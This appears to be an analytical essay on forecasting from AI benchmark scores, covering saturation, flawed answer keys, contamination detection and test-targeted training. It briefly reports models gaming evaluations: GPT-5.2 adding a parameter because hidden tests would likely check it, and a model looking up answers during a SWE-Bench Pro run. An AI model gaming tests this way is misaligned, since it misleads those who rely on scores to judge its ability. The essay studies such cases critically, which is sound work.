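Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-only benchmarks. They selected benchmarks that appeared in at least five of 61 evaluation reports that major developers released between January 2022 and November 2025. They then added others from widely cited papers and from searches for underrepresented kinds of benchmark. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's properties and its top five scores. Twenty-nine benchmarks had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. That is nearly half, but the index is sensitive to α, so the share would change with other settings.

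Their abstract states that saturation increases with age. In the simple comparison, 42.9% of benchmarks under two years old were saturated, against 54.5% of those over five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. Age had one of the most consistent effects, however, in a regression that also included test size, popularity, format and other properties. With only 60 benchmarks and so many explanatory variables, this evidence is suggestive at best. The 42.9% is probably more useful to a forecaster, because it means a new benchmark has a substantial chance of no longer separating the top models within two years.

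The other consistent effect was that larger benchmarks were less saturated. Part of this follows directly from the formula. If the example benchmark had 5,000 questions and the same scores, its index would fall from 0.85 to 0.59. The advice to build larger tests is sound because they can detect smaller differences between models, but the result doesn't show that models take longer to master them.

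The study's most surprising claim, that keeping test questions private gives no protection against saturation, rests on a comparison of 56 public benchmarks with only four private ones. In slides on the same work, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) list private test sets under "Myth Busting" as something that does not prevent saturation. But even if none of the four private benchmarks had been saturated, the result would have missed the usual 5% threshold, because with 29 saturated benchmarks out of 60, four drawn at random would all be unsaturated 6.5% of the time. Comparing the index values themselves is more sensitive, but not by enough. If the values have a standard deviation of 0.35, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 0.35 either way on a scale from 0 to 1, so the study would probably not detect even a large effect of privacy.

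The claim also does not distinguish between two reasons scores can rise. Models may have learned the answers in training, or they may have become better at mathematics. Secrecy is meant to prevent the first but cannot prevent the second, so a private benchmark that saturates because models can now solve its problems has worked as intended.

### Saturation and stagnation

Top models can also be tied well below the ceiling, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. The distinction matters for a forecast because scores on a stagnant benchmark may rise again with the next advance in training or tools, while scores on a saturated one have no room to rise. Akhtar and Reuel give the first ARC-AGI benchmark, a set of visual puzzles, as an example of stagnation that ended.

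The index can't distinguish saturated benchmarks from stagnant ones, because it uses the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling. LiveBench, a regularly updated benchmark, gets an index of 0.99 because its top five models were within 1.1 points of each other, even though they scored only about 79%. The 29 benchmarks classified as saturated may therefore include some stagnant ones.

However, a low plateau can reflect a limit of the task rather than stagnation. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues that every task has a limit set by how far the question determines the answer. If a question is ambiguous and the key accepts only one interpretation, even a perfect model will sometimes choose the other. Majumdar sorted benchmarks by task type and calculated the same index for each. The highly saturated mathematics benchmarks all had near-perfect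 top scores, while most writing benchmarks, and some question-answering benchmarks with ambiguous questions, had levelled off well below 100%. The theory predicts this pattern, but it would also appear if current models were simply worse at writing.

The best way to tell whether a benchmark is saturated is to compare its top score with a separate estimate of the ceiling. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the 290 private problems in the old FrontierMath Tiers 1 to 3, with a standard error of about 2.9 points. The ceiling of 57% was 2.4 standard errors higher. The test was nearly exhausted, with about 7 points left to gain rather than the 50 implied by a ceiling of 100%. LiveBench's 79% could reflect either saturation or stagnation, and nobody can tell which until someone audits the questions.

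### FrontierMath Tier 4 from 6% to 98%

Tier 4 shows how quickly a benchmark can saturate. It appeared in July 2025 with 50 problems, two of them public. AI World reported that OpenAI's o4-mini had the best early score, 6.3%, and that most leading models scored zero. The same article quoted the mathematician Terence Tao predicting that the easier Tier 3 problems would "resist AIs for several years". By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting 98% on Tier 4 for GPT-6 Astra.

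The table adjusts the old scores for a 60% ceiling. Epoch reported the count for GPT-5 Pro, and the other counts follow from the percentages.

| Model | Version | Private problems solved | Score | Share of reachable score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | old | 3 of 48 | 6.3% | 10% |
| GPT-5 Pro | old | 6 of 48 | 13% | 21% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | old | 9 of 48 | 19% | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | old | 18 of 48 | 38% | 63% |
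| GPT-6 Astra | corrected | 40 of 41 | 98% | 98% |

The published scores rise by 4.2 logits from GPT-5.4 Pro to GPT-6 Astra. After adjusting for fixes to the test, the rise is 3.2 logits, so the fixes account for about a quarter of the apparent gain.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* logs other changes made during the series. In November 2025, Epoch raised the token budget tenfold because models were increasingly running into the limit, but it reran only a selection of recent, high-performing models. In January 2026, it found that its grader had rejected correct answers to one problem and that another problem was misstated, and it adjusted the affected models' scores. Each problem was worth 2.1 points, which is a lot when the best models are below 20%. Three of the 48 problems also counted against Gemini 3 Pro because of repeated connection errors, so its true score may have been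 a few points higher.

Scores on other recent benchmarks have risen at a similar pace. OpenAI reports that frontier models went from 23.3% to 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro in eight months. It also claims that GPT-6 Astra has saturated ExploitBench, with a score of 100%, and ARC-AGI-3, although ARC-AGI-3 scores still have plenty of room to rise under the Standard harness.

### How a ceiling distorts the trend

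Suppose that a benchmark has a ceiling of 60%, like the old Tier 4, and that ability on its sound questions rises by a steady 1.39 logits a year. A forecaster who assumes a ceiling of 100% will see this:

| Year | Sound questions solved | Published score | Actual logit | Logit assuming a 100% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 12% | −1.39 | −1.99 |
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 0 | −0.85 |
| 2 | 80% | 48% | 1.39 | −0.08 |
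| 3 | 94% | 56% | 2.77 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 98.5% | 59% | 4.16 | 0.37 |

The apparent gain falls from 1.1 logits in the first year to 0.1 in the last, while the real gain stays the same. The logit transformation normally corrects for flattening near the ceiling, but it fails here because it uses the wrong ceiling. By year 4 the forecaster would probably conclude that progress had stalled. The choice of ceiling also changes the date at which a fitted curve reaches a given score, and some forecasts can't come true because they require a score above the real ceiling. A question about whether any model would reach 70% on the old Tier 4 was almost certain to resolve "no", however good the models became.

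Knowing the correct ceiling helps less once models score close to it. On the corrected Tier 4, 39 correct answers out of 41 give a logit of 2.97, 40 give 3.69, and 41 give infinity. Because a single problem can change the logit this much, scores in this range are almost useless for measuring how fast the best models are improving.

Other measures show that models still differ and improve after one benchmark has flattened. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) found that the top five coding models were within 1.3 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified but spread over 9.1 points on GPQA Diamond. The frontier of Epoch AI's capability index has risen linearly by about 14 points a year since September 2024, while several of its component benchmarks saturated. The index avoids flattening because Epoch keeps adding harder tests.

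Saturation also tends to end the series, because developers and evaluators then drop the test. The forecaster loses the data just as the old trend becomes hardest to extend. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a mathematics benchmark on 1 September, two days before GPT-6 Astra's release. The benchmark consists of 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026, and a model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave each model a budget of $300 per problem, and GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%.

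The 14-month trend on Tier 4 can't be used directly to forecast this new score, because the same model scored 98% on one test and 3% on the other. The ceiling is also harder to estimate. The new test has no answer key that could contain errors, but nobody had solved any of the problems when Bloom chose them, so nobody knows how many a model could ever solve for $300.

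## Checking from outside whether test questions leaked into training

No model can have learned the answers to FrontierMath Erdős from old web pages, because no answers existed then. The questions and answers of most other benchmarks were public for months or years before developers trained the newest models, and outsiders have to infer a leak from how a model answers.

Tests for leaked questions differ in the access they need to the model. With black-box access, an investigator sees only the model's text. With gray-box access, the investigator also sees the probability the model gave to each token. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, point out that the accurate detection methods need gray-box access. This is a problem for forecasters, because most frontier scores come from closed models.

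### Asking a model to recite the test

The most direct check, which requires only black-box access, is to give a model part of a test question and ask for the rest. If the model reproduces a long, distinctive passage word for word, that passage was almost certainly in its training data. A short or predictable passage is much weaker evidence, since any competent model can complete a stock phrase.

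According to *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2026), most black-box methods have two parts. The investigator adds a "hook" to the prompt that guides the model towards the text, for instance by naming the benchmark and the question number. The investigator also alters the text, perhaps by hiding a word, and checks whether the model restores the original. In TS-Guessing, a method described in the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), the investigator hides a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and asks the model to fill it in. A capable model can work out the right answer, but it has no way to work out which wrong answers the examiner chose.

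A model that fails to recite a question may still have seen it. Developers may have trained it not to reproduce copyrighted text, or it may have learned enough from the leaked question to answer it without remembering the wording. Successful guesses are also getting harder to interpret. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* raises the possibility that recent models reason too well for anyone to tell whether they remembered a passage or deduced it.

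Another obstacle is the number of queries required, since the investigator may have to sample whole passages many times. Lau and colleagues found that the signs of earlier exposure are in a few highly informative tokens. Their method therefore queries the model only at selected points and uses its errors to estimate how much information the surrounding text gave it. It needed about a third as many queries as choosing the points at random, and it separated seen from unseen text better than earlier black-box methods. They also tried it on closed frontier models, but only to explore what it can and can't reveal, since nobody outside the company can check the results without the true training data.

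### Statistical membership tests

A membership test estimates whether a particular text was in the training data. It usually needs gray-box access. The simplest version calculates the average log-probability of the text's T tokens:

L = (1/T) × sum of ln P(token, given the tokens before it)

Training a model on a text raises the probability the model assigns to it, so a leaked question should have a higher L than a clean one. A plain, conventional sentence also has a high L, whether or not it leaked. Some methods correct for this by subtracting the text's L under a reference model that was not trained on it.

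Researchers rate these tests by their AUROC, the chance that the test ranks a randomly chosen leaked question above a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect test gives 100%. When leaks are rare, even a fairly good test can flag more clean questions than leaked ones. For example, if 25 of 500 questions have leaked, a test that flags 80% of leaked questions and 10% of clean ones will flag 20 leaked questions and about 48 clean ones.

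The tests often perform much worse on recent models. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites systematic evaluations in which the values for seen and unseen texts overlapped so much that researchers could hardly separate them. It also cites work in which small changes in wording changed the result.

Paraphrased copies are a serious problem because they can teach a model the answer without repeating the question's wording. A translated question, for example, shares almost no tokens with the original but teaches the same answer. *Beyond the Black Box* reports experiments in which masked, augmented or noisy copies of test examples raised scores almost as much as clean data from the same domain. It also cites evidence that larger models are more sensitive to contamination. A leak can therefore inflate a score while leaving little evidence for a membership test to detect.

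### Detection after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, which developers now rely on to improve reasoning, can erase the evidence of an earlier leak. In this kind of training, a model makes its own attempts at a task and a program rewards the successful ones. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a three-billion-parameter model on test material and then applied 280 steps of reinforcement learning. Before those steps, a membership test called LiRA had an average AUROC of 91.49% on three sets of competition mathematics problems. Afterwards, LiRA did little better than guessing, and the extra training had also raised the model's scores.

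This was a small model, and 280 steps is a short run. According to the paper, reasoning models typically need thousands of steps before their performance improves much. Longer training seems unlikely to restore the lost signal, although nobody can verify this on a closed frontier model.

Test questions can also enter during reinforcement learning. The model is then rewarded for the right answer rather than trained to reproduce the question's text, so the probability it assigns to that text need not rise. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025), presented as the first systematic study of this problem, introduced RL-MIA, a set of simulated leaks in mathematics and logic. It also proposed a detector, Self-Critique, based on the observation that a model's choices become more narrowly concentrated after reinforcement learning. Measuring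 that concentration directly requires token probabilities, which again limits the detector's use on closed models. For a closed reasoning model released in 2026, a clean result from a membership test is therefore very weak evidence that no test questions leaked.

### Altered questions and newly written tests

An investigator can check whether a model does worse on questions it can't have seen, instead of looking for signs of memorization. This needs only black-box access.

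An investigator can check for leaks with little effort by altering existing questions. For a mathematics problem, this means changing the names and numbers, working out the new answer, and giving the model both versions. A model that has only memorised the original answer will fail the altered version. But a model that learned the method from a leaked solution will pass both, so the check won't detect that leak. The alteration can also make a question harder, for instance by producing awkward arithmetic, and then a model that never saw the original will do worse too. Comparing the drop in scores across several models helps separate leakage from added difficulty, because added difficulty should affect all of them.

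Writing a whole new test to the same specification costs more but gives a clearer result. For GSM1k, the classic example, researchers at the data company Scale AI wrote about a thousand school arithmetic problems in 2024 to match GSM8K, a public benchmark from 2021. Some model families scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while many leading models of the time lost little. Those models are now obsolete, so the result isn't evidence about current ones, but the design is still useful.

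The gap between the two scores gives a rough estimate of the leak. Suppose a share k of the public questions leaked, the model answers all of those correctly, and the leaked questions are no easier than the rest. Then

k = (public score − new score) / (1 − new score)

A model that scores 80% on the public test and 75% on the new one would have been trained on (0.80 − 0.75)/0.25, or 20%, of the public questions. If training on a question doesn't guarantee a correct answer, the true share is higher. The standard error of the 5-point gap is about 1.9 points when each test has 1,000 questions, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 100 questions in each, it is 5.9 points, and the gap could easily be due to chance.

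The estimate depends on the old and new tests being equally hard, which is easier to arrange for school arithmetic than for research mathematics or software repair. Later models can also train on the new questions if they are published. Training on similar exercises raises scores on both tests, so comparing the scores does not reveal it.

### Questions from before and after the cutoff

If a benchmark's questions are dated, an investigator can split them at the model's training cutoff, the date after which the developer added no more data, and compare the model's scores on the two sets. *Beyond the Black Box* describes this approach for competition problems and calls the effect of contamination on complex reasoning there "particularly stark". The method needs black-box access and a reliable cutoff date.

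Later questions may simply be harder. An older model can serve as a control if its own training ended before anyone wrote any of the questions. Here is a hypothetical result:

| Model | Questions before the newer model's cutoff | Questions after it | Change in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer model | 70% | 55% | −0.65 |
| Older model | 50% | 45% | −0.20 |

The older model's drop suggests that the later questions are a little harder. The newer model drops by a further 0.45 logits, which may be due to leaks. With 200 questions in each group and independent answers, the standard error of that extra drop is about 0.29 logits, so an apparent leak worth ten percentage points could still be chance.

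The cutoff date also causes problems. A developer may stop collecting web pages in January but add newer exercises during post-training in June. Examiners also reuse old ideas, so a question with a recent date may closely resemble one that has been online for years. Both problems hide leaks by contaminating the group of questions assumed to be clean. The second is harder to correct because the question's date doesn't reveal it.

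### The AIME 2025 shift test

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, reversed the date comparison by keeping the exam fixed and splitting the models into those released before and after it. They used AIME 2025, an American high-school mathematics competition from February 2025, and compared it with MATH-500. All the models came out after MATH-500, so leaks from that test could have affected any of them. Leaks specific to AIME 2025 should affect only models released after 6 February 2025.

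Zhang and colleagues assume that both scores follow S-shaped curves in training compute. If so, the logit of one score is roughly a straight-line function of the logit of the other. They fitted

logit(AIME score) = α + β × logit(MATH-500 score) + γ × (1 if released after the exam, otherwise 0) + error

The first two terms predict a model's AIME score from its general mathematical performance, and γ measures how far the later models exceed that prediction. Suppose two models both score 95% on MATH-500, a logit of 2.94. With made-up values of α = −2.5, β = 1 and γ = 0.4, the one released before the exam should get a logit of 0.44 on AIME, or 61%, and the one released afterwards should get 0.84, or 70%, so the shift is nine percentage points.

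To avoid comparing weak early models with strong later ones, Zhang and colleagues kept only the 90 models in the range of MATH-500 scores that both groups covered. The estimate of γ was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15). They conclude that there is no clear evidence of inflated AIME scores overall, but that modest effects remain possible.

A p-value of 0.15 means the estimate was about 1.44 times its standard error, so the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.36 to 2.36 times the estimate. In the made-up example, γ would lie between −0.14 and 0.94, and the later model's expected AIME score would lie between 57% and 80%, compared with 61% without a shift. That range would include both no inflation and an inflation of 19 points. The real data can't exclude a shift in logits twice as large as the estimate, though the size of that shift depends on the actual size of γ.

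A significant result would not have proved a leak either. Models released after February 2025 also had newer training methods, and developers may have trained them harder on competition mathematics. If these changes help more on AIME than on the easier MATH-500 problems, γ will be positive without any leak. Noise in the MATH-500 scores can also push γ upwards, because it makes β too small, and γ then includes some of the newer models' general improvement.

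Other errors can make inflation look smaller than it is. A model released in March 2025 may have finished training before the exam took place, which would shrink the measured shift. If newer models had also seen more of MATH-500, the regression would predict AIME scores that are too high and hide inflation on AIME.

The test also averages over models, so it can miss large gains in a few of them. If 5 of 45 later models had gained a full logit from leaked questions and the others nothing, the average shift would be only 0.11 logits. This matters to a forecaster because a single model can set the frontier score. Zhang and colleagues give an example of such an outlier among small open models, Benchmaxx-Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, whose name suggests it was tuned for benchmarks. It scored 48% on a set of hard mathematics problems, while the next-best model built on the same base scored 8%. They don't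 try to establish the cause, but a gap that large is a good reason to examine a model before including it in a trend.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented case of leakage on a major benchmark comes from OpenAI, which helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and abandoned it in February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the benchmark. (These scores are hard to reconcile with the "nearly 100%" in press coverage of Stanford's AI Index.)

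Its staff selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers examined each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require details of one particular solution | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for features the description never mentions | 18.8% | 26 |
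| Other flaws | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

In one task, the tests import a function called get_annotation. The task description doesn't mention that name, so a correct repair that gives the function another name fails. Another task came from a change that fixed three faults, and the tests check all three although the description covers only one.

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in an AI coding benchmark, choosing ones that a strong model had trouble with. It found flaws in 82 of them, which is 59.4% of the audited tasks but 16.4% of the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* applied the first figure to the whole benchmark, reporting that at least 59.4% of its tasks are flawed.

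OpenAI first suspected leaks when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One task, involving the Django software, required a parameter called edit_only that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had introduced this parameter around version 4.1, and added it because the hidden tests would probably check for it.

OpenAI then automated the recitation check. For every task in the benchmark, GPT-5 prompted three other models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, for up to 15 turns. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's description, original fix and tests, and let it change its approach after each reply. A second model graded how much specific information the replies contained. For the strongest cases, another model checked that GPT-5's prompts hadn't revealed too much, and people reviewed the examples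 OpenAI published.

All three models reproduced details of some tasks. GPT-5.2, given a task number and part of the description, supplied the exact condition that the original programmer had added. Claude Opus 4.5 named the right file and function and quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task number, returned details of the description and the fix, including the exact new pattern for valid usernames.

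These examples are strong evidence that the models had trained on at least some of the original material, but they don't show how much this raised the scores. OpenAI states that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but it didn't publish how much more likely or how many tasks were affected. Its check of SWE-Bench Pro is the closest thing to a control. The same procedure found fewer and milder cases there, and no model reproduced a complete fix. This makes it less likely that the procedure merely elicited plausible guesses from capable models.

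OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the outcome. The Decoder notes that a leaked benchmark can make rivals, especially open models, look better than they are. But OpenAI implicated its own model too, and anyone can compare the passages it published with the original fixes.

### Whether a score above 84% shows exposure

If 82 tasks are impossible, an honest model can solve at most 418 of 500, or 83.6%. It is tempting to conclude that any score above about 84% reveals exposure to the answers. The arithmetic gives the minimum number of flawed tasks a model must have passed:

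| Score | Tasks solved | Flawed tasks passed, at least | Share of the 82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 420 | 2 | 2% |
| 90% | 450 | 32 | 39% |
| 95% | 475 | 57 | 70% |

But OpenAI called the flawed tasks "extremely difficult or impossible", so a model might solve some of them without having seen the answers. OpenAI acknowledges that a model might guess the name get_annotation. Familiarity with a project's conventions would make that more likely. So a model could easily score 85% or 86% without leaked test questions in its training data.

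Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives a lower estimate of the flaws. Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed", but it earlier put the error rate at 5% to 10%, which would mean a ceiling of 90% to 95%. OpenAI's reviewers examined the most suspicious tasks more closely, and the FrontierMath case showed how much a lighter check can miss. However, OpenAI's reviewers may have counted tests that are unfair but passable. Together, the two estimates put the ceiling between about 84% and 95%.

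Evaluators don't all use the same tasks, either. Epoch runs 484 of the 500 because the other 16 don't work reliably on its systems, and OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5. If all 16 tasks Epoch leaves out were among OpenAI's 82, the ceiling on Epoch's version would rise to 86.4%. That is an extreme case, since models had solved 11 of the 16 at least once.

A model can also get a high score by looking up answers during the test, as happened on SWE-Bench Pro, and no check of what it memorized would reveal that. Epoch guards against this by blocking network access and deleting the part of each project's history that contains the later fix.

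Deciding what counts as exposure is also difficult. GPT-5.2 knew about edit_only from the history of Django, and a human expert on Django might know it too. This knowledge is useful for work on Django, but it won't help a model repair a new fault whose fix nobody has published. Any points it adds to a benchmark score should therefore count as inflation when the score is used to forecast ability on new software.

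A score below 84% doesn't rule out leakage. The record was 80.9% when OpenAI published its audit, so GPT-5.2 was below the supposed threshold when it solved those 31 tasks. I would therefore treat a score of 84% as a reason to inspect a model's answers to the flawed tasks. A score above 95%, from a harness that prevents copying, would be much stronger evidence of leakage. The model would have to pass at least 70% of OpenAI's flawed tasks, and its score would exceed even the ceiling implied by Epoch's lowest error rate.

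The choice of ceiling also changes the trend. The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% is 0.35 logits with a ceiling of 100% and 1.25 logits with a ceiling of 83.6%. Some unknown part of the rise may reflect exposure to the test questions.

### What developers say about filtering

Developers can remove known test questions before training. To help them, benchmark authors can put a canary string, a unique code, in their files so that developers can find and discard any document containing it. In its audit, OpenAI recommends strict filtering by canary strings, password protection for published test sets, and additional contamination checks for any benchmark built from public web data.

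OpenAI recommends this filtering but doesn't describe how it filtered GPT-5.2's data or how much it removed. Its own results show the limits of filtering. The bug reports and fixes in SWE-bench Verified were public on GitHub before the benchmark existed, so they contain no canary string. Paraphrases and translations of a question will usually omit the string too. OpenAI says contamination is difficult for developers to avoid because the projects in the benchmark are widely used and discussed.

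A forecaster should therefore read a developer's statement that it "filtered for contamination" as a claim to have removed particular copies of test questions. To interpret it, outsiders would need to know which benchmarks the developer searched for, how close a match had to be, whether the filter covered post-training data, and how excluding the matching questions changed the score. The companies in the 2025 transparency index did not publish even the overlap figures.

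### Private questions in the Artificial Analysis index

Evaluators can also keep their questions or answers secret. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) raised the weight of private, held-out tests in its Intelligence Index from 20% to 40%, saying this would make the index harder for developers to game. Version 5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) announced on 27 October, increased that weight to 60%.

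The gap between the leader and the best open-weights model grew from 3 points in version 4.3 to 12 in version 5, where Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro has 46. Kimi K3.1 Pro is listed as open-weights, but its developer had not yet released the weights. The best models with released weights, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, score 32, below Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 at 36.

In *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, the Chinese technology news site IT之家 took this to mean that the new index had removed score inflation caused by optimising for public questions. The component scores don't support so simple an explanation, because the largest gaps are on two tests that Artificial Analysis's methodology does not mark as private. The last column below multiplies each gap by the test's weight in the index. Kimi's FrontierCode score comes from IT之家.

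| Test | Private? | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Points of the overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Diamond | no | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | no | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | yes | 15% | 46% | 25.5% | 3.1 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | yes | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 |

The two public tests account for about 7 of the 12 points, and secrecy can't explain a gap on questions everyone can see. Artificial Analysis also changed the index at the same time, removing three tests, adding two and revising three others. Some of the new tasks require long sequences of actions or specialist scientific knowledge, so a model that is relatively weak at those will fall in the ranking even if it never saw a leaked question. The list of models changed too, so the 3-point and 12-point gaps are between different pairs of models.

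Even a drop on private tests alone could have several causes. FrontierCode 2.0 gives credit only for changes that a project's maintainer would accept, so a model that writes working but untidy code will do worse there than on a test that only runs the code. Another model may have trained on tasks similar to the public ones, which improves its public score without any leaked answers. To isolate leakage, an evaluator would have to split one pool of questions at random into public and private halves, run the same models on both with the same harness, and look for models whose scores drop more than the others' on the private half.

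One change in version 5 comes somewhat closer to this. Artificial Analysis removed the public questions from AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge, along with questions that had become too easy. It also added new questions and corrected faulty ones. Scores on the test's own index fell by an average of 2 points and a median of 0.6. Removing easy questions should lower scores by itself, so the drop is little evidence that the public questions had inflated the typical model's score, though the other changes could have hidden a small effect.

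## Accounting for training aimed at the test

Keeping a benchmark's questions secret stops developers from training on the answers, but it doesn't stop "training on the test task", because developers usually know the benchmark's subject and format. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) introduced the term in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* and measured how much the practice distorts comparisons between models.

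Developers aim training at benchmarks in several ways. Some add question-and-answer exercises to the pre-training data. StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their datasets to look more like such exercises. The Gemma and Llama 3 teams tried different mixtures of pre-training data and used benchmark results to choose among them, so the benchmarks influenced the training even if nobody wrote practice questions.

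Training aimed at the test isn't cheating, because a model that will answer users' questions should be trained to answer questions, and this can be done without using any from the test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare it to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which gave some runners an advantage. The organisers didn't ban it, and other athletes took it up. This training complicates forecasting because successive models may have had different amounts of it. If each generation gets more than the last, scores rise faster than ability.

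### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models, which are models that have gone through pre-training but not post-training. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and their developers had disclosed enough for the team to estimate training compute. The team split the models at November 2023, because technical reports begin to mention these practices around then, and fitted

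score = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × (1 if trained after November 2023, otherwise 0) + error

Here r is the guessing score, C is training compute, and c is the point at which models start to do better than guessing. θ is the newer models' average lead over older models with the same compute. It was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The team then gave all 56 models the same practice by fine-tuning them, or training them further on a small dataset. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics exercises. The older models generally improved much more than the newer ones. The table gives the gap between the two groups in percentage points, regardless of which was ahead. For the last five benchmarks, which are harder, the team reused the models it had already fine-tuned.

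| Benchmark | Gap before equal practice | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| BBH | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MATH, hardest level | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The remaining gaps on MMLU-Pro and MATH are statistically significant. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the practice material didn't match these tests well enough. For example, MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, while most of the practice questions had four. But newer models may simply be better at these tasks.

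The team also created the lead deliberately by fine-tuning some of the older models. These scored 8.6 points higher than untouched copies on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. When the team then fine-tuned both groups further, each gap shrank to 0.6 points.

On MMLU, the newer models had mostly become better at the multiple-choice format. Evaluators normally run two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge (school-level questions, unrelated to ARC-AGI) and HellaSwag (common sense), without showing the model a list of options, and check which answer it gives the highest probability. The newer models had no significant lead when tested this way, but they led by 11 to 12 points when the team rewrote the same questions as lettered multiple choice. Leaked answers are an unlikely explanation, because the questions were the same. On MMLU itself, the lead disappeared when the team removed the lettered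 options.

The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because 600,000 exercises teach mathematics as well as a format. The newer models may already have had real skill that the older ones picked up during the practice. The estimate is also imprecise. In a separate causal analysis, the team estimated that the part of the lead not explained by practice was 0.0 points, with a standard error of 3.2, so a true advantage of 6 points is still possible.

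### Slower progress and fewer sudden gains

Equal practice also reduced the measured rate of progress. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues calculated how much models trained since November 2023 had raised the best score at each level of compute. After equal practice, the improvement was about a sixth as large on MMLU and a fifth as large on GSM8K. The gains in a series of frontier scores would shrink by less than this, because they also include gains from larger training runs.

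Training on practice questions also made some apparently sudden gains gradual. Small models score no better than guessing on MMLU, but beyond a certain amount of compute, scores climb steeply. This pattern, called emergence, is hard to forecast because the early scores give no sign of the coming rise. Without practice questions, the older models' scores began to rise at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. After 64,000 practice questions, the rise began at 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 23 times less compute. A straight line in log compute explained 63% of the variation in scores before the practice and 95% after it. This suggests that many of the smaller models had relevant knowledge but couldn't handle the test format.

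### Later work on equal preparation

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They fine-tuned every model separately on each benchmark's own training questions, then checked whether different benchmarks ranked the models in the same order. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76. If there are no ties, two benchmarks agreed on average on about 76% of pairs before fine-tuning and 88% after it. Unequal training for the tests therefore seems to cause much of the disagreement between benchmarks, at least among these models, which had no more than 14 billion parameters.

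The choice of training data can affect a model's benchmark score. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small model on four datasets, and its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. They propose a method that needs only one question with a known answer. It uses reinforcement learning to train the model first on that question, then on the benchmark's own questions without their answers. In the second step, the model makes 32 attempts at each question, and a program rewards the attempts that match the most common answer. The first step can be essential. When Wang and Heckel skipped it on a medical benchmark, one model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses.

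The researchers used the method to check how much post-training had improved mathematical reasoning. Fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B had reported scores averaging 27 points above the base model's, but this lead almost vanished once all the models had the same preparation. On MATH-500, the reported scores were 0.6% for a small Llama model and 50.0% for a version with further training. After preparation, the two scored 40.5% and 46.3%. The scores from before preparation come from other researchers' papers, so differences in prompts and settings may explain part of the change. DeepSeek-R1-Distill kept a consistent lead. It had learned from a stronger model, which may have taught it more than the test format.

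### Near-duplicates and look-alike exercises

No clear boundary separates leaked questions from practice questions. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists paraphrases, solution fragments, forum discussions and synthetic data as material that can still point to the right answer after a developer has removed the exact test questions.

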